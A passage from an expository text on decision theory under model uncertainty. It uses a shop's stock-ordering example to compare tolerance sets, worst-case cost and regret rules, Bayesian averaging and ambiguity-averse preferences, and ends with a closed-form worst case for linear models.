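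So the set contains f* with probability at least 1 − δ, which is the first part of Tulabandhula and Rudin's Theorem 6.1. The second part is the (1 − δ)(1 − δₑ)ᵐ guarantee for m new cases, which also relies on the noise band. That band is the weak point because its width depends on the scatter around f*, and f* is unknown.

The tolerance is also very large. With M = 1, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 records, the term with the square root is 0.18 before adding anything for the complexity of the class. If the best tree misclassifies 30% of records, the set would include trees that misclassify 48%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Reducing that term to 0.01 would take about 330,000 records. The shop has 20 records, and with 32 or fewer the term exceeds M, so the set excludes nothing.

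For a finite class of models, Tulabandhula and Rudin replace the Rademacher average with a term that depends on the logarithm of the number of models. With 1,000 records, the tolerance is 0.12 for a class of 1,000 models and 0.17 for a class of a trillion. The size of the class has little effect on the tolerance, which comes mostly from having few records.

For common classes, such as linear models with bounded coefficients, the learning-theory tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, more slowly than the chi-squared tolerance, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The width of the shop's range is proportional to √ε, so with 100 times as many records, the range would be 10 times narrower under the chi-squared rule but only about three times narrower under the learning-theory rule.

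Tulabandhula and Rudin suggest replacing the theoretical term with a tuned parameter and varying the size of the set to see how the results change. Using a tuned parameter in this way is common practice. Support vector machines, a popular classification method, also do not minimise the theoretical bounds that inspired them.

### Likelihood thresholds

An analyst who is willing to describe the noise can get a much smaller tolerance. The likelihood of a model is the probability (or probability density) that it gives to the records. The rule is to keep every model whose likelihood is at least a fraction α of the highest. For lines with normal noise, this gives the same ellipse as before, with

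ε = 2 × log(1/α) × 400/n

With 20 days, a tolerance of 20 corresponds to α = 0.61, so the set keeps lines that make the records at least 61% as likely as the fitted line does. With 2,000 days, the same tolerance would keep lines that make the records up to 5 × 10²¹ times less likely than the fitted line does.

Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, use this rule to model people who learn from data without trusting any single theory of how the data arise. After each observation, the person compares all the original theories again and drops those whose likelihood is less than α times the highest, so a dropped theory can return later. In one example, a person draws balls from a series of urns to work out the colour of one ball, which is the same in every urn. The range of probabilities they consider narrows during a run of black draws and widens when a white ball interrupts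 the run.

Dropping theories matters because updating all of them may not narrow the set enough. If the initial theories differ greatly, or evidence barely changes some of them, the set can stay as wide as it was at the start. Philosophers call this problem inertia, and *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes it.

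Epstein and Schneider mostly use α = 0.15, which matches a statistical test at the 5% level when there is one unknown quantity. For the shop, this α gives an ε of 76, close to the 77 needed for a single prediction. They apply the same α to an investor who estimates the average return on American stocks from monthly data going back to 1926. After t months, the investor considers every average within 1.96 × σ/√t of the sample mean, where σ is the standard deviation of monthly returns, and invests as if the least favourable one were right. This investor would have held 5.8% of their wealth in stocks at the end of 1976 and 59.3% at the end of 2004. By their formula, about half of that rise comes from the narrower range of averages and the rest from a higher estimate.

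They also allow for uncertainty that never goes away. The investor may believe that poorly understood factors shift returns from month to month, and may add a fixed margin to each side of the range. The shop could do the same if it suspects that customers' response to heat changes from year to year. Its tolerance would then shrink as records accumulate, but the range of predictions would never narrow to a single value.

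Wang, Glynn and Ye (2013), in *Likelihood Robust Optimization for Data-driven Problems*, apply a likelihood threshold to whole distributions instead of lines. If demand can take k different values, and the records contain Nᵢ days with value i out of N in total, their set contains every list of probabilities pᵢ for which

Σ Nᵢ log pᵢ ≥ Σ Nᵢ log(Nᵢ/N) − ½ × χ²

where χ² is the level that a chi-squared variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds 5% of the time. The sum on the right is the highest log-likelihood possible, which the observed frequencies achieve. For large samples, the set contains the true distribution with a probability of about 95%, in the Bayesian sense of starting from a uniform prior and updating on the records.

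In one test of the method, a seller loses 1 for each unsold unit and 1 for each missed sale. When 1,000 past demands came from an exponential distribution, the best order was 35 units. Treating the observed frequencies as exact gave an order of 37 and an expected cost 0.2% above the minimum. The 95% set gave an order of 46 and an expected cost 3.5% above the minimum, but its worst-case expected cost over the set was 53.71, compared with 55.75 for the order of 37. The 3.5% increase is large for a seller with 1,000 records, partly because the set has to cover the probabilities of up to 200 demand levels when the seller is choosing only one quantity.

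### Covering the model and protecting the decision

A set can protect a decision without containing the true model. Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, showed this with another seller's problem, in which the order was fixed at 30 units. In each of 1,000 trials, he drew 30 past demands from a roughly exponential distribution, built a set of distributions designed to contain the true one 95% of the time, and computed the lowest and highest expected loss over the set. The interval between them contained the true expected loss in 99.6% of the trials when demand had five possible levels, and in all of them when it had ten or more.

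The set was larger than necessary because its size allowed for errors in every probability. With 20 demand levels there are 19 free probabilities, but the expected loss of a fixed order is a single number. Lam therefore replaced the chi-squared threshold for 19 degrees of freedom, 30.1, with the threshold for one, 3.84. The coverage of the expected loss fell to between 94% and 95.4%, close to his 95% target.

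These smaller sets often leave out the true distribution. If demand can take any value in a range, they always leave it out, because every distribution in the set puts all its probability on the demands already observed. The interval for the expected loss still works fairly well. In Lam's tests with continuous demand, it contained the true value in 92.8% of trials with 30 records and 94.5% with 50.

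A seller who compares many orders and picks the best needs a somewhat larger set. One of the orders may look good only by chance in the sample, so the bound has to hold for all of them at once. Lam shows how to compute the required size from the data. The size depends on how strongly the estimation errors for different orders are correlated. If they are perfectly correlated, no increase is necessary.

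If we ignore noise, the shop's profit from any order depends only on average demand at 35 °C, so an ε of 77 protects every order it might place for that day. The set with ε = 77 contains the true line in only 85% of samples, but that doesn't matter for tomorrow. To use one set at every temperature, the shop would need an ε of 120.

With more coefficients, the difference is much greater. For a linear model with 100 coefficients, 95% joint coverage requires a threshold of 124 instead of 3.84, which makes the range for any single prediction 5.7 times as wide.

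In *Near-Optimal Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gupta (2015) takes a Bayesian approach, starting with the probabilities that the analyst gives to different models after seeing the data. A decision that meets a constraint for every model in the set must also meet it in reality with, say, 95% probability. Gupta identifies the smallest convex set that satisfies this requirement as the amount of data grows, and shows that popular sets based on confidence regions are significantly larger. For the shop, with a flat prior and a constraint that fails only if demand is too low, the smallest set is an ellipse with an ε of 54.

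Gupta's guarantee holds even when the analyst chooses the decision after seeing the data, because its probabilities are conditional on those data, but it depends on the prior. The advantage of a larger set that covers the true model is that it stays valid for decisions and constraints that nobody considered when building it.

### Models that the records could not tell apart

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who developed a form of robust control for decision-makers who distrust their own model, calibrate the size of the set with detection error probabilities. Take the fitted model and one alternative, and imagine that a fair coin decides which of them generates a new sample as long as the real one. A statistician sees the sample and picks the model with the higher likelihood. The detection error probability is the chance that the statistician picks wrongly:

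½ × P(wrong if the fitted model is right) + ½ × P(wrong if the alternative is right)

The chance that a statistician picks the wrong one of two models from a sample is 50% if the models give identical predictions for such samples, and close to zero if the statistician could almost certainly tell from the sample which one is right. The decision-maker chooses a level, commonly between 10% and 20%, and protects against alternatives that the statistician would confuse with the fitted model at least that often. The reasoning is that there is little point in guarding against a model that the statistician could almost certainly have ruled out from the records.

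For the shop, every line on the edge of the ellipse has the same detection error probability, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −½√(nε/400). With ε = 20, this is 31% for 20 days and about 3 in 10 million for 2,000 days.

| Criterion | ε with 20 days | Range at 35 °C | ε with 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% coverage against low demand only, at 35 °C | 54 | 137 to 183 | 0.54 |
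| Detection error probability of 20% | 57 | 136 to 184 | 0.57 |
| 95% coverage at 35 °C | 77 | 132 to 188 | 0.77 |
| 95% coverage at every temperature | 120 | 125 to 195 | 1.2 |
| Detection error probability of 10% | 131 | 124 to 196 | 1.3 |

Each of these tolerances is a constant times 400/n. The largest is less than two and a half times the smallest, while going from 20 days to 2,000 divides all of them by 100. So adjusting the tolerance for the sample size matters more than picking exactly the right criterion.

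Detection error probabilities do not require the true model to be in the class. But the threshold of 10% or 20% is a convention, and it does not depend on how much harm each alternative would do. The method also cannot separate the effect of heat from the effect of weekends if every hot day in the records fell on a weekend. A model in which heat has the effect and one in which the weekend does then have a detection error probability of 50%, so lowering the threshold removes neither of them.

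### Larger sets for higher stakes

None of these criteria depends on what the decision-maker stands to lose. In *Confidence and decision*, the economist Brian Hill (2013) proposes that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a person should have in a probability judgement before relying on it. He represents confidence by nested sets of probability distributions. Fewer judgements hold for every distribution in a larger set, and those that do are the ones the person holds most firmly (Hill, 2022).

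The shop's ellipses form such a family. The judgement that average demand at 35 °C is at least 140 units holds for every line in the ε = 20 set, where the lowest prediction is 146, but not for every line in the ε = 77 set, where the lowest is 132. On Hill's view, the shop could reasonably rely on this judgement for a single day's order but refuse to do so when signing a supply contract that could bankrupt it.

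One objection is that the costs already account for the stakes, since a loss that would bankrupt the shop should count as a very large cost. A Bayesian would add that beliefs should depend on evidence and not on what someone stands to lose. Hill can answer the point about beliefs, because in his proposal the family of sets stays the same whatever the stakes, and only the choice of which set to use changes. The remaining disagreement is about whether the stakes should affect that choice when they already affect the costs. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, argues that they should, and that his account compares well with other non-Bayesian theories by the usual standards of rationality.

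Measuring the stakes is a more practical difficulty. They could be the largest possible loss, the gap between the best and worst results, or either of these as a share of the shop's savings. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) sets out a class of models with different definitions of the stakes, so the theory leaves the choice of measure open.

The measure can also depend on how someone divides up a decision. Suppose 100 shops in a chain all use the same fitted line. Each manager sees a small daily order and uses a small set of models, while head office sees the high combined stakes of all 100 orders and uses a large set. Head office judges the stakes more accurately, because if the line is wrong, all 100 shops lose money on the same day. Anyone who adopts Hill's rule should therefore measure the stakes over all the decisions that depend on the same model.

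Even with an agreed measure, someone has to decide how quickly the set of models should grow with the stakes. Sales data cannot settle this, because the right rate depends on how cautious the owner wants to be. It is best to choose the rate before seeing which orders it leads to, since otherwise the owner can adjust it until it supports the order they already preferred.

### Choosing and checking a tolerance

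The shop can start by deciding whether the set has to cover a single prediction or the whole model. For one order on one day, covering a single prediction is enough, so 77 is a reasonable starting point, or 98 after allowing for the estimated noise variance. A set meant for many decisions should cover the whole model. If the class is too complicated for a chi-squared formula, the shop can simulate new samples from the fitted model, refit the model to each one, and record how far the original model's loss on that sample exceeds the refitted model's loss. The level that this gap exceeds in 5% of the simulations is an approximate tolerance for covering the whole model.

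The shop should then test the tolerance on records it did not use for fitting. It can leave out one day at a time, fit the line to the other 19, build the interval for the missing day, and count how often demand falls outside it. This tests the lines and the noise band together, because the shop observes only actual demand, not the average demand that a line predicts. If the shop tunes the tolerance on part of the data and then uses all of it, it should keep the constant that multiplies 400/n and recalculate ε, because a tolerance tuned on 10 days is twice as large as the same criterion requires for 20.

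Twenty test days can reveal only serious mistakes. An interval that fails on 10% of days instead of the intended 5% will still fail at most once in 20 independent test days 39% of the time. Most of the test days are also mild, so they provide little evidence about 35 °C. A harder test is to fit the line to the 15 coolest days and check whether the intervals contain demand on the five hottest. The shop should not simply choose the tolerance that earned the highest average profit on the test days. Ordinary days dominate that average, so the chosen tolerance will usually be too small for the unusual day that prompted the exercise.

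Finally, the shop should report its decision for a range of tolerances. One simple cautious rule is to order enough for the lowest prediction in the set. Under this rule, the shop would order 160 units with no protection (ε = 0), 146 at ε = 20, 132 at ε = 77 and 125 at ε = 120. The order changes fastest when the tolerance is small, because the width of the range of predictions grows with √ε. Raising ε from 0 to 20 reduces the order by 14 units, while raising it from 77 to 120 reduces it by only seven.

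For a yes-or-no decision, the most useful figure is the tolerance at which the answer changes. If the supply contract makes sense only when average demand at 35 °C is at least 140 units, the answer changes from yes to no at ε = 40. Every criterion in the table gives a tolerance above 40, so the shop can turn the contract down without deciding which criterion is best. The shop could also have chosen a target instead of a tolerance, by starting from the 140 units and finding the largest tolerance that still meets it.

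## Choosing a rule for the worst case

With a tolerance of 20, the near-optimal lines predict between 145.86 and 174.14 units for tomorrow. A tolerance of 77 would suit the shop's 20 days of records better, but it would only move the orders calculated below further in the same directions. As before, the shop ignores outcome noise.

Under every line in the set, an order of 180 earns less than one of 174.14, and an order of 140 earns less than one of 145.86. Decision theorists agree that nobody should pick an option when another is never worse and sometimes better, so both can be ruled out. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) says the hard part is choosing among the options that remain. Here, every order between 145.86 and 174.14 remains, because each is the best order for some line.

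### Worst-case cost and worst-case regret

Stated for profits, the worst-case cost rule picks the order whose lowest profit over the set is highest. An order of q earns 3q if it sells out and 4D − q if demand D is smaller than q. The lowest profit therefore comes from the lowest line:

- 3q, if q is at most 145.86;
- 4 × 145.86 − q, if q is larger.

The first expression rises with q and the second falls, so the best order is 145.86, where the two are equal. It earns 437.57 whichever line is right.

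The worst-case regret rule compares each profit with what the shop could have earned if it had known the right line. The best profit for demand D is 3D. Each unsold unit costs the shop 1 and each missed sale costs it 3, so the largest regret from an order of q is the larger of

q − 145.86 and 3 × (174.14 − q)

The two are equal at q = (145.86 + 3 × 174.14)/4 = 167.07, where both are 21.21. Any other order makes one of them larger. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) finds a similar balance for a seller whose records do not show unmet demand, where the best order makes very high and very low demand equally damaging. The rule has a long history in stock ordering, and *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (2026) credits it to Perakis and Roels (2008).

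| Order | Profit if demand is 145.86 | Profit if demand is 160 | Profit if demand is 174.14 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145.86 (worst-case cost) | 438 | 438 | 438 | 85 |
| 160 (fitted line) | 423 | 480 | 480 | 42 |
| 167.07 (worst-case regret) | 416 | 473 | 501 | 21 |
| Best order for that demand | 438 | 480 | 522 | 0 |

The same set of lines lowers the order by 14 units under the worst-case cost rule and raises it by 7 under the regret rule. The worst-case cost rule protects only against days with few customers, when profit is lowest. Missed sales on a busy day never affect the lowest profit, but they do count as regret, and here they cost three times as much as unsold stock.

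The regret order lies a fixed fraction of the way up the range. The fraction is the cost of a missed sale divided by the combined cost of a missed sale and an unsold unit, which is 3/4 for the shop. The regret order is not always above the fitted line. If each unit cost 2 instead of 1, the fraction would be 1/2 and the order would be 160. If each unit cost 3, the fraction would be 1/4 and the order would be 152.93. The worst-case cost order would stay at 145.86 in both cases.

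*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* points out that people sometimes confuse the two rules, but they agree only in special cases. They agree, for example, when the best attainable profit is the same under every model. Regret is then a constant minus profit, so minimising the largest regret also maximises the lowest profit. In the shop, the best attainable profit ranges from 438 to 522 across the models, so this condition doesn't hold.

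When there are only two options, the regret rule can require a random choice. Suppose a supplier offers the shop a deal that adds 30 to profit if the highest line is right and takes away 10 if the lowest is. Accepting risks a regret of 10, and refusing risks a regret of 30. If the shop accepts with probability 3/4, its expected regret is 7.5 under either line. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that the rule always requires a random choice when there are two options and either might be better. A chain of 100 shops could accept the deal in 75 of them instead of choosing at random. Randomising does not help with the size of an order, because ordering the average of several quantities is at least as good as picking one of them at random.

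### Improving on an existing decision

A shop that already has an order in place may care mainly about not making things worse. If that baseline order is q₀, the baseline rule picks the order q that solves

maximum over q of [ minimum over f in the near-optimal set of profit(q, f) − profit(q₀, f) ]

Under this rule, the shop cannot do worse than the baseline if the true line is in the set. Keeping q₀ gives a gain of zero under every line, so the best worst-case gain is at least zero. The gain under the true line is at least as large as the worst-case gain, so it is also at least zero.

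With a baseline of 160, the shop stays at 160, because ordering more would waste the extra units under the lowest line and ordering less would miss sales under the fitted line. The same argument works for any baseline inside the range, so the rule changes the order only when the baseline is outside it. A shop planning to order 200 would cut its order to 174.14 and gain 25.86 under every line.

An example in *Robust Data-Driven Decisions Under Model Uncertainty* (2022) shows the value of this guarantee. One option pays 2/3 for certain, and the other is a bet that pays 1 with an unknown probability. Without data, the probability could be anything, and the regret rule selects the certain payment. If data narrow the probability to between 0.6 and 1, the bet's largest regret falls from 2/3 to below the certain payment's 1/3, so the rule selects the bet. But if the true probability is 0.62, the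 bet is worth less than the certain payment, and ignoring the data would have led to a better decision. With the certain payment as the baseline, the baseline rule would still have selected it, because the bet could be worth as little as 0.6.

In exchange for this safety, the rule keeps the shop's baseline at 146 even if the only reason for that number is that someone chose it carelessly years ago. The guarantee matters most when a working policy already exists, as it usually does when policies are learned from logged data.

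### The case for guarding against the worst

Wald adapted minimax reasoning from game theory, where a player protects against the opponent's most damaging move. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper published in 1989, quote his 1950 book, in which he called the minimax solution reasonable when the experimenter has no known prior distribution. The obvious objection is that customers are not opponents and do not stay at home to hurt a shop that has ordered too much. The rule therefore needs a justification that does not depend on an adversary.

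One argument for a worst-case rule comes from choices that many people make and defend. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes two urns of 100 balls. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and urn B holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. A correct guess at the colour of a ball wins $100. Many people do not mind which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability explains this. If they think black has a chance below 1/2 in urn B, red has a chance above 1/2, and they should prefer to bet on red from urn B.

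A set of probabilities does explain it. Suppose someone thinks that the chance of black in urn B is between 40% and 60%, and values each bet by its lowest expected prize. Either bet on urn B is then worth $40, and either bet on urn A is worth $50.

It is less clear how common such choices are. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve's *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?* measured what odds on one colour made people indifferent between betting on it and betting on colours whose odds were unknown. Treating the unknown colours as equally likely predicted the answers better than worst-case reasoning did, and ambiguity aversion appeared only as a secondary effect. But Ellsberg's argument did not depend on how many people choose this way, because Leonard Savage had defended the axioms these choices violate as rules that a reasonable person would want to follow after reflection. Ellsberg found that some people,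 including Savage himself, kept their choices even after seeing the conflict.

Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out which principles lead to the worst-case rule. Their theorem uses five axioms about a person's preferences:

- Weak order: the person can compare any two options, and the comparisons are consistent with one another.
- Certainty-independence: mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, does not change which one the person prefers.
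- Continuity: if the person prefers f to g and g to h, then f with a small enough chance of h is still better than g, and h with a small enough chance of f is still worse.
- Monotonicity: an option that is at least as good in every state of the world is at least as good overall.
- Uncertainty aversion: if the person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of the two is at least as good as either.

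Ellsberg's urns show why someone might accept the last axiom. A person who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black from urn B has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. Mixing the two bets this way hedges against the unknown proportions. In the standard theory, mixing two options with any third option never changes which one a person prefers, so this kind of hedging has no value. Gilboa and Schmeidler require the preference to stay the same only when the third option is a sure outcome, which cannot serve as a hedge.

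They prove that a person satisfies these axioms exactly when the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility, for some utility function and some closed, convex set of probability distributions. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent between all options. It comes from the person's preferences, not from records of past sales. The theorem shows that worst-case reasoning over some set is coherent, but not that the shop should use the near-optimal set.

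In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) justify the rule in a way more closely linked to data. They consider a decision-maker who states a profit level for each case and wants these levels to be as high as possible on average, while profit reaches the stated level at least, say, 95% of the time overall. In finance, such a level is called value at risk. Suppose the decision-maker knows only that each case comes with a set of outcomes, and that these sets contain the actual outcome 95% of the time. Kiyani and colleagues prove that choosing the action whose lowest profit across the set is highest is then minimax optimal, meaning that no other policy does better against the least favourable distribution consistent with that coverage.

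They also prove that, with well-designed sets, this rule does as well as the best policy of someone who knows the full distribution. The choice of set affects how much profit the rule can guarantee. With the earlier outcome interval around the fitted line, 121 to 199, the worst-case order is 121, which earns at least 362 on 95% of 35 °C days if that line is right. But high demand never lowers the shop's profit, so the interval doesn't need an upper limit. The set of all demands above 127 also has 95% coverage, and its worst-case order is 127, which raises the guaranteed profit to 381.

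This argument is about sets of outcomes, so it applies to the near-optimal set only after the shop adds a noise band with known coverage. The 95% is an average over all cases, so the best policy may accept more failures on the days when protection costs most, which could be the shop's hot days. Kiyani and colleagues note that their results extend to separate guarantees for chosen groups of cases, so a shop could require 95% coverage for hot days considered separately.

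### When one model sets the order

The worst-case cost order depends entirely on the lowest line in the set. The rule gives that line as much weight as one that fits almost perfectly, and gives no weight to a line just outside the tolerance.

The problem can be more serious in a larger class. Suppose the set also contained one odd tree that predicts 80 units at 35 °C. The worst-case cost order would fall from 146 to 80, even if a million other models in the set predicted more than 145. The regret order would fall a quarter as far, from 167 to 151, because that order lies three quarters of the way from the lowest prediction to the highest.

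One reply is that the tolerance already accounts for fit. If the shop thinks the odd tree is too implausible to guard against, its tolerance is too large or its class of models is too broad, and it should correct that openly instead of blaming the rule. The shop can also inspect the model that determines the order, and may find that the tree relies on a single mistyped record. But adjusting the tolerance only moves the cut-off, and the models inside it still count equally.

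Another response is to multiply the regret under each model by a weight for that model before taking the maximum, as in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013). If the shop weights each line by its likelihood, it orders about 167.7 units. It needs no tolerance because, as lines become more extreme, their weights shrink faster than their regrets grow.

The shop could also describe demand in more detail. *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) presents a method that protects against every demand distribution with a given range, mean and mean absolute deviation, instead of every demand in the range. According to the paper, minimax ordering can be too conservative, but the method's orders performed well in simulations compared with those of a seller who knew the full distribution.

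In some problems, evidence cannot change the worst-case choice. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well people do under the current policy and how many of them would prefer a new one, but not by how much. Whatever the vote, the new policy could turn out worse, so the worst-case cost rule keeps the current one. With welfare measured from 0 to 1, the regret rule adopts the new policy if the share of people who prefer it exceeds average welfare under the current one. For example, if average welfare is 0.6 and 70% prefer the new policy, the planner switches.

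### How an unused option can change the choice

A different weakness of regret is that its ranking of two options can depend on what else is available. Suppose the shop could fill the same shelf with pastries, which would earn 500 if the lowest line is right and 350 if the highest is, with profit falling linearly in between. The regret rule rejects pastries because their largest regret is 172.

The offer changes the order even though the shop doesn't sell the pastries. If the lowest line is right, the best available profit is now 500 instead of 438, so every order has a larger regret in that case. The two regrets now balance at an order of 151.46 units, 16 fewer than before, where both are 68. The worst-case cost order stays at 145.86 because the pastries' lowest profit is only 350.

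This violates a common principle of rational choice, that adding an option should not change the ranking of the others. Defenders of regret can reply that the rule measures missed opportunities, and a new option adds an opportunity that can be missed. That may well matter to an owner who must explain to investors why the shop didn't sell pastries, but an owner who cares only about how much money the shop makes has no reason to care about it. Anyone who uses the rule should settle the list of realistic options in advance, because a colleague could otherwise change the decision by adding an option that nobody intends to take.

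### Averaging profits over the models

A Bayesian would object to both worst-case rules because some lines are more plausible than others given the records. On this view, the shop should give each line a probability and choose the order with the highest average profit. This differs from averaging the lines' predictions, which only gives the forecast of 160.

With a flat prior and a known noise variance of 400, the Bayesian's belief about average demand at 35 °C is a normal distribution with mean 160 and standard deviation 14.14. A unit costs 1 and sells for 4, so one more is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it is above 25%. The best order is therefore 169.5, the level that demand has a 75% chance of staying below. Its average profit under this belief is 462. The worst-case cost order averages 433, so the Bayesian would say it wastes 29 guarding against one line at the edge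 of the set.

The regret order of 167.07 averages 461.7, almost the same as the Bayesian's own order. The two averages are close because a Bayesian who thought every demand between 145.86 and 174.14 equally likely would order the amount three quarters of the way up that range, which is exactly 167.07. Similarly, in the voting example, the regret rule leads the planner to the same choice as a Bayesian who expects the new policy's welfare to be at the midpoint of its possible range.

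The main difficulty for the Bayesian is the prior. It hardly matters with enough varied records, but when the records cannot separate two models, their posterior odds equal their prior odds. Suppose again that every hot day in the records was a weekend day, and that tomorrow is a hot Tuesday. A model in which only heat affects sales predicts 160 units, and one in which only weekends do predicts 100. The sales records give no reason to prefer a 30% prior chance for the heat model to a 20% one, yet a Bayesian who chooses 30% orders 160 units and one who chooses 20% orders 100.

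With the same two models, the shop would order 100 under the worst-case cost rule and 145 under the regret rule. Neither rule requires a prior, but the shop still makes a judgement when it decides to guard against both models, however unlikely it thinks one of them is.

### Rules between averaging and the worst case

Ellsberg's own proposal was one of the simplest compromises. As Ellsberg described it, people in such situations don't expect the worst, but act as if it were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. His rule scores an option by

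ρ × (result under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (worst result over the set)

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the estimate. For the shop, each extra unit between 145.86 and 160 adds 3 to profit under the fitted line and takes 1 from profit under the lowest line. The shop orders 160 if ρ is above 1/4 and 145.86 if it is below. The rule combines the two views, but in this problem the order jumps from one to the other.

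Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, offer a more gradual compromise. For each model, the decision-maker computes the option's expected utility, applies an increasing function φ to it, and averages the results over the models:

Σ over models of [ probability of the model × φ(expected utility under the model) ]

If φ is a straight line, this is the Bayesian average. If φ is concave, flattening as utility rises, a loss under one model outweighs an equal gain under an equally likely one. Klibanoff and colleagues call this ambiguity aversion. They derive φ(x) = −(1/α)e^(−αx) as the case in which this aversion is constant, with a larger α meaning more caution. The table gives the shop's orders for several values of α, with profit as utility and the Bayesian's normal belief about demand. To illustrate α, the middle column gives the sure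 profit the shop would value as highly as an even chance that the right model gives 400 or 500.

| α | Sure profit worth an even chance of 400 or 500 | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 169.5 |
| 0.01 | 438 | 164.4 |
| 0.02 | 428 | 159.4 |
| 0.05 | 414 | 144.9 |

As α grows without limit, the order approaches the worst-case order for the models to which the shop gives some probability. If the shop gave probability only to lines in the near-optimal set, its order would never fall below 145.86. The order in the table keeps falling because the normal belief sets no lower limit on demand.

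Klibanoff and colleagues also criticise the worst-case rule for failing to separate what people know from how cautious they are. When one person guards against a larger set of models than another, we can't tell whether they know less or are more cautious. If the set represents only evidence, as the near-optimal set is meant to, then everyone who uses the rule must be extremely cautious about the models inside it. Their own rule represents beliefs with probabilities and caution with φ. But it needs probabilities for the models, so it doesn't help a shop that cannot defend a prior.

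Variational preferences keep the worst case but do not need a prior. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, score an option by

minimum over p of [ expected utility under p + c(p) ]

where p is a probability distribution over the states of the world, and c(p) is a penalty that is larger for less plausible distributions. A bad result under an implausible model then does less to lower the score. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is the special case in which c is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. The robust control of Hansen and Sargent is another special case, in which the penalty grows with the distribution's distance from the decision-maker's own model. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) applies variational preferences to statistical estimation.

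A natural penalty for the shop is a fixed weight times a line's excess loss, which is the amount by which its training loss exceeds the lowest. The best-fitting line that predicts 152 units at 35 °C has an excess loss of 6.4, so a weight of 2.5 gives it a penalty of 16. The best order is then 156, which scores 468 under both the fitted line (3 × 156) and the line that predicts 152 (4 × 152 − 156 + 16). With a weight of 1 the best order is 150, and in general it is 160 − 10/weight. Because this rule has no cut-off, the order doesn't depend on a line at the edge of a set. But the shop still has to choose the weight, just as it had to choose the tolerance.

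### Which rule suits which problem

The worst-case cost rule makes most sense when falling below some level would do serious harm. If the shop owes 430 in rent tomorrow night and has no savings, only orders between about 143 and 153 cover the rent under every line. The fitted order and the regret order would both leave the shop short of the rent if the lowest line is right. The rule also helps when people dispute the cost of a unit, because it gives the same order, 145.86, at any unit cost below the selling price.

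For a routine order with no such threshold, the worst-case cost rule is hard to defend. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) compares how well different ways of turning data into a decision perform, using the example of when to replace buses. The shop can compare its ordering rules in the same way. Suppose it repeatedly recorded 20 days, fitted a line and applied each rule with ε = 20. Whichever line was true, the average shortfall from the best profit on a 35 °C day would be 47 under the worst-case cost rule, 23 if the shop trusted the fitted line, and 18 under the regret rule.

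The regret rule works well when missed gains matter as much as losses and the list of options is stable. It requires reliable figures for the cost of ordering too much and too little, because the size of the order depends on the ratio of the two. The baseline rule suits a hospital or public agency when its current practice works acceptably well and making things worse would be much harder to excuse than failing to improve them. It is a poor choice when the current practice is arbitrary or already failing.

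Averaging over models, with or without extra caution, is best when the data can largely determine the probabilities. If the models differ mainly in ways the shop cannot test with its records, it should at least try several priors and see whether its order changes.

The shop doesn't need to choose between the rules when they agree. With ε = 20, every line in the set predicts more than the 140 units the supply contract requires, so the shop should sign under any of the three rules. With ε = 77, it would refuse under the worst-case cost rule but might sign under the regret rule if the contract's possible gains were large enough.

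## Computing the worst-case decision

The shop could find its orders with a little algebra because it had one quantity to choose and one prediction to worry about. Larger problems need a computer, and at first they look impossible even for one. Under the worst-case cost rule, the shop looks for the order q with the highest guaranteed profit t:

maximise t, such that profit(q, f) ≥ t for every line f in the near-optimal set

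The ellipse contains infinitely many lines, so this problem has two unknowns and infinitely many constraints.

Nearly all of those constraints are redundant. If profit reaches t under the line that hurts the shop most, it reaches t under every other line too. The shop's profit is the smaller of 3q and 4f(35) − q, where f(35) is the line's prediction at 35 °C, so the constraint splits into two:

- 3q ≥ t
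- 4f(35) − q ≥ t for every f in the set

The first constraint does not involve the line. The second is hardest to meet when the prediction is lowest, at 145.86, so the shop can replace it with 4 × 145.86 − q ≥ t. This leaves two ordinary constraints. Zhu and colleagues split a seller's problem in the same way. The remaining work is to find the lowest or highest value of a prediction over the whole set.

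### The closed form for linear models

Suppose the decision depends on νᵀβ, a weighted sum of the model's coefficients β. For a prediction, the weights ν are the inputs at the query point. Let A = XᵀX/n. The near-optimal set then contains every β with (β − β̂)ᵀA(β − β̂) ≤ ε, and the largest value of νᵀβ over this set follows in three steps.

1. Let u = A^½(β − β̂), where A^½ is the symmetric matrix whose square is A. The condition becomes uᵀu ≤ ε, which turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius √ε.
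2. The amount by which νᵀβ exceeds its fitted value is νᵀ(β − β̂), which equals (A^−½ν)ᵀu.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product is at most the length of A^−½ν times the length of u. The first length is √(νᵀA⁻¹ν) and the second is at most √ε. The product reaches this limit when u has length √ε and points in the same direction as A^−½ν.

The largest value is therefore

νᵀβ̂ + √(ε × νᵀA⁻¹ν)

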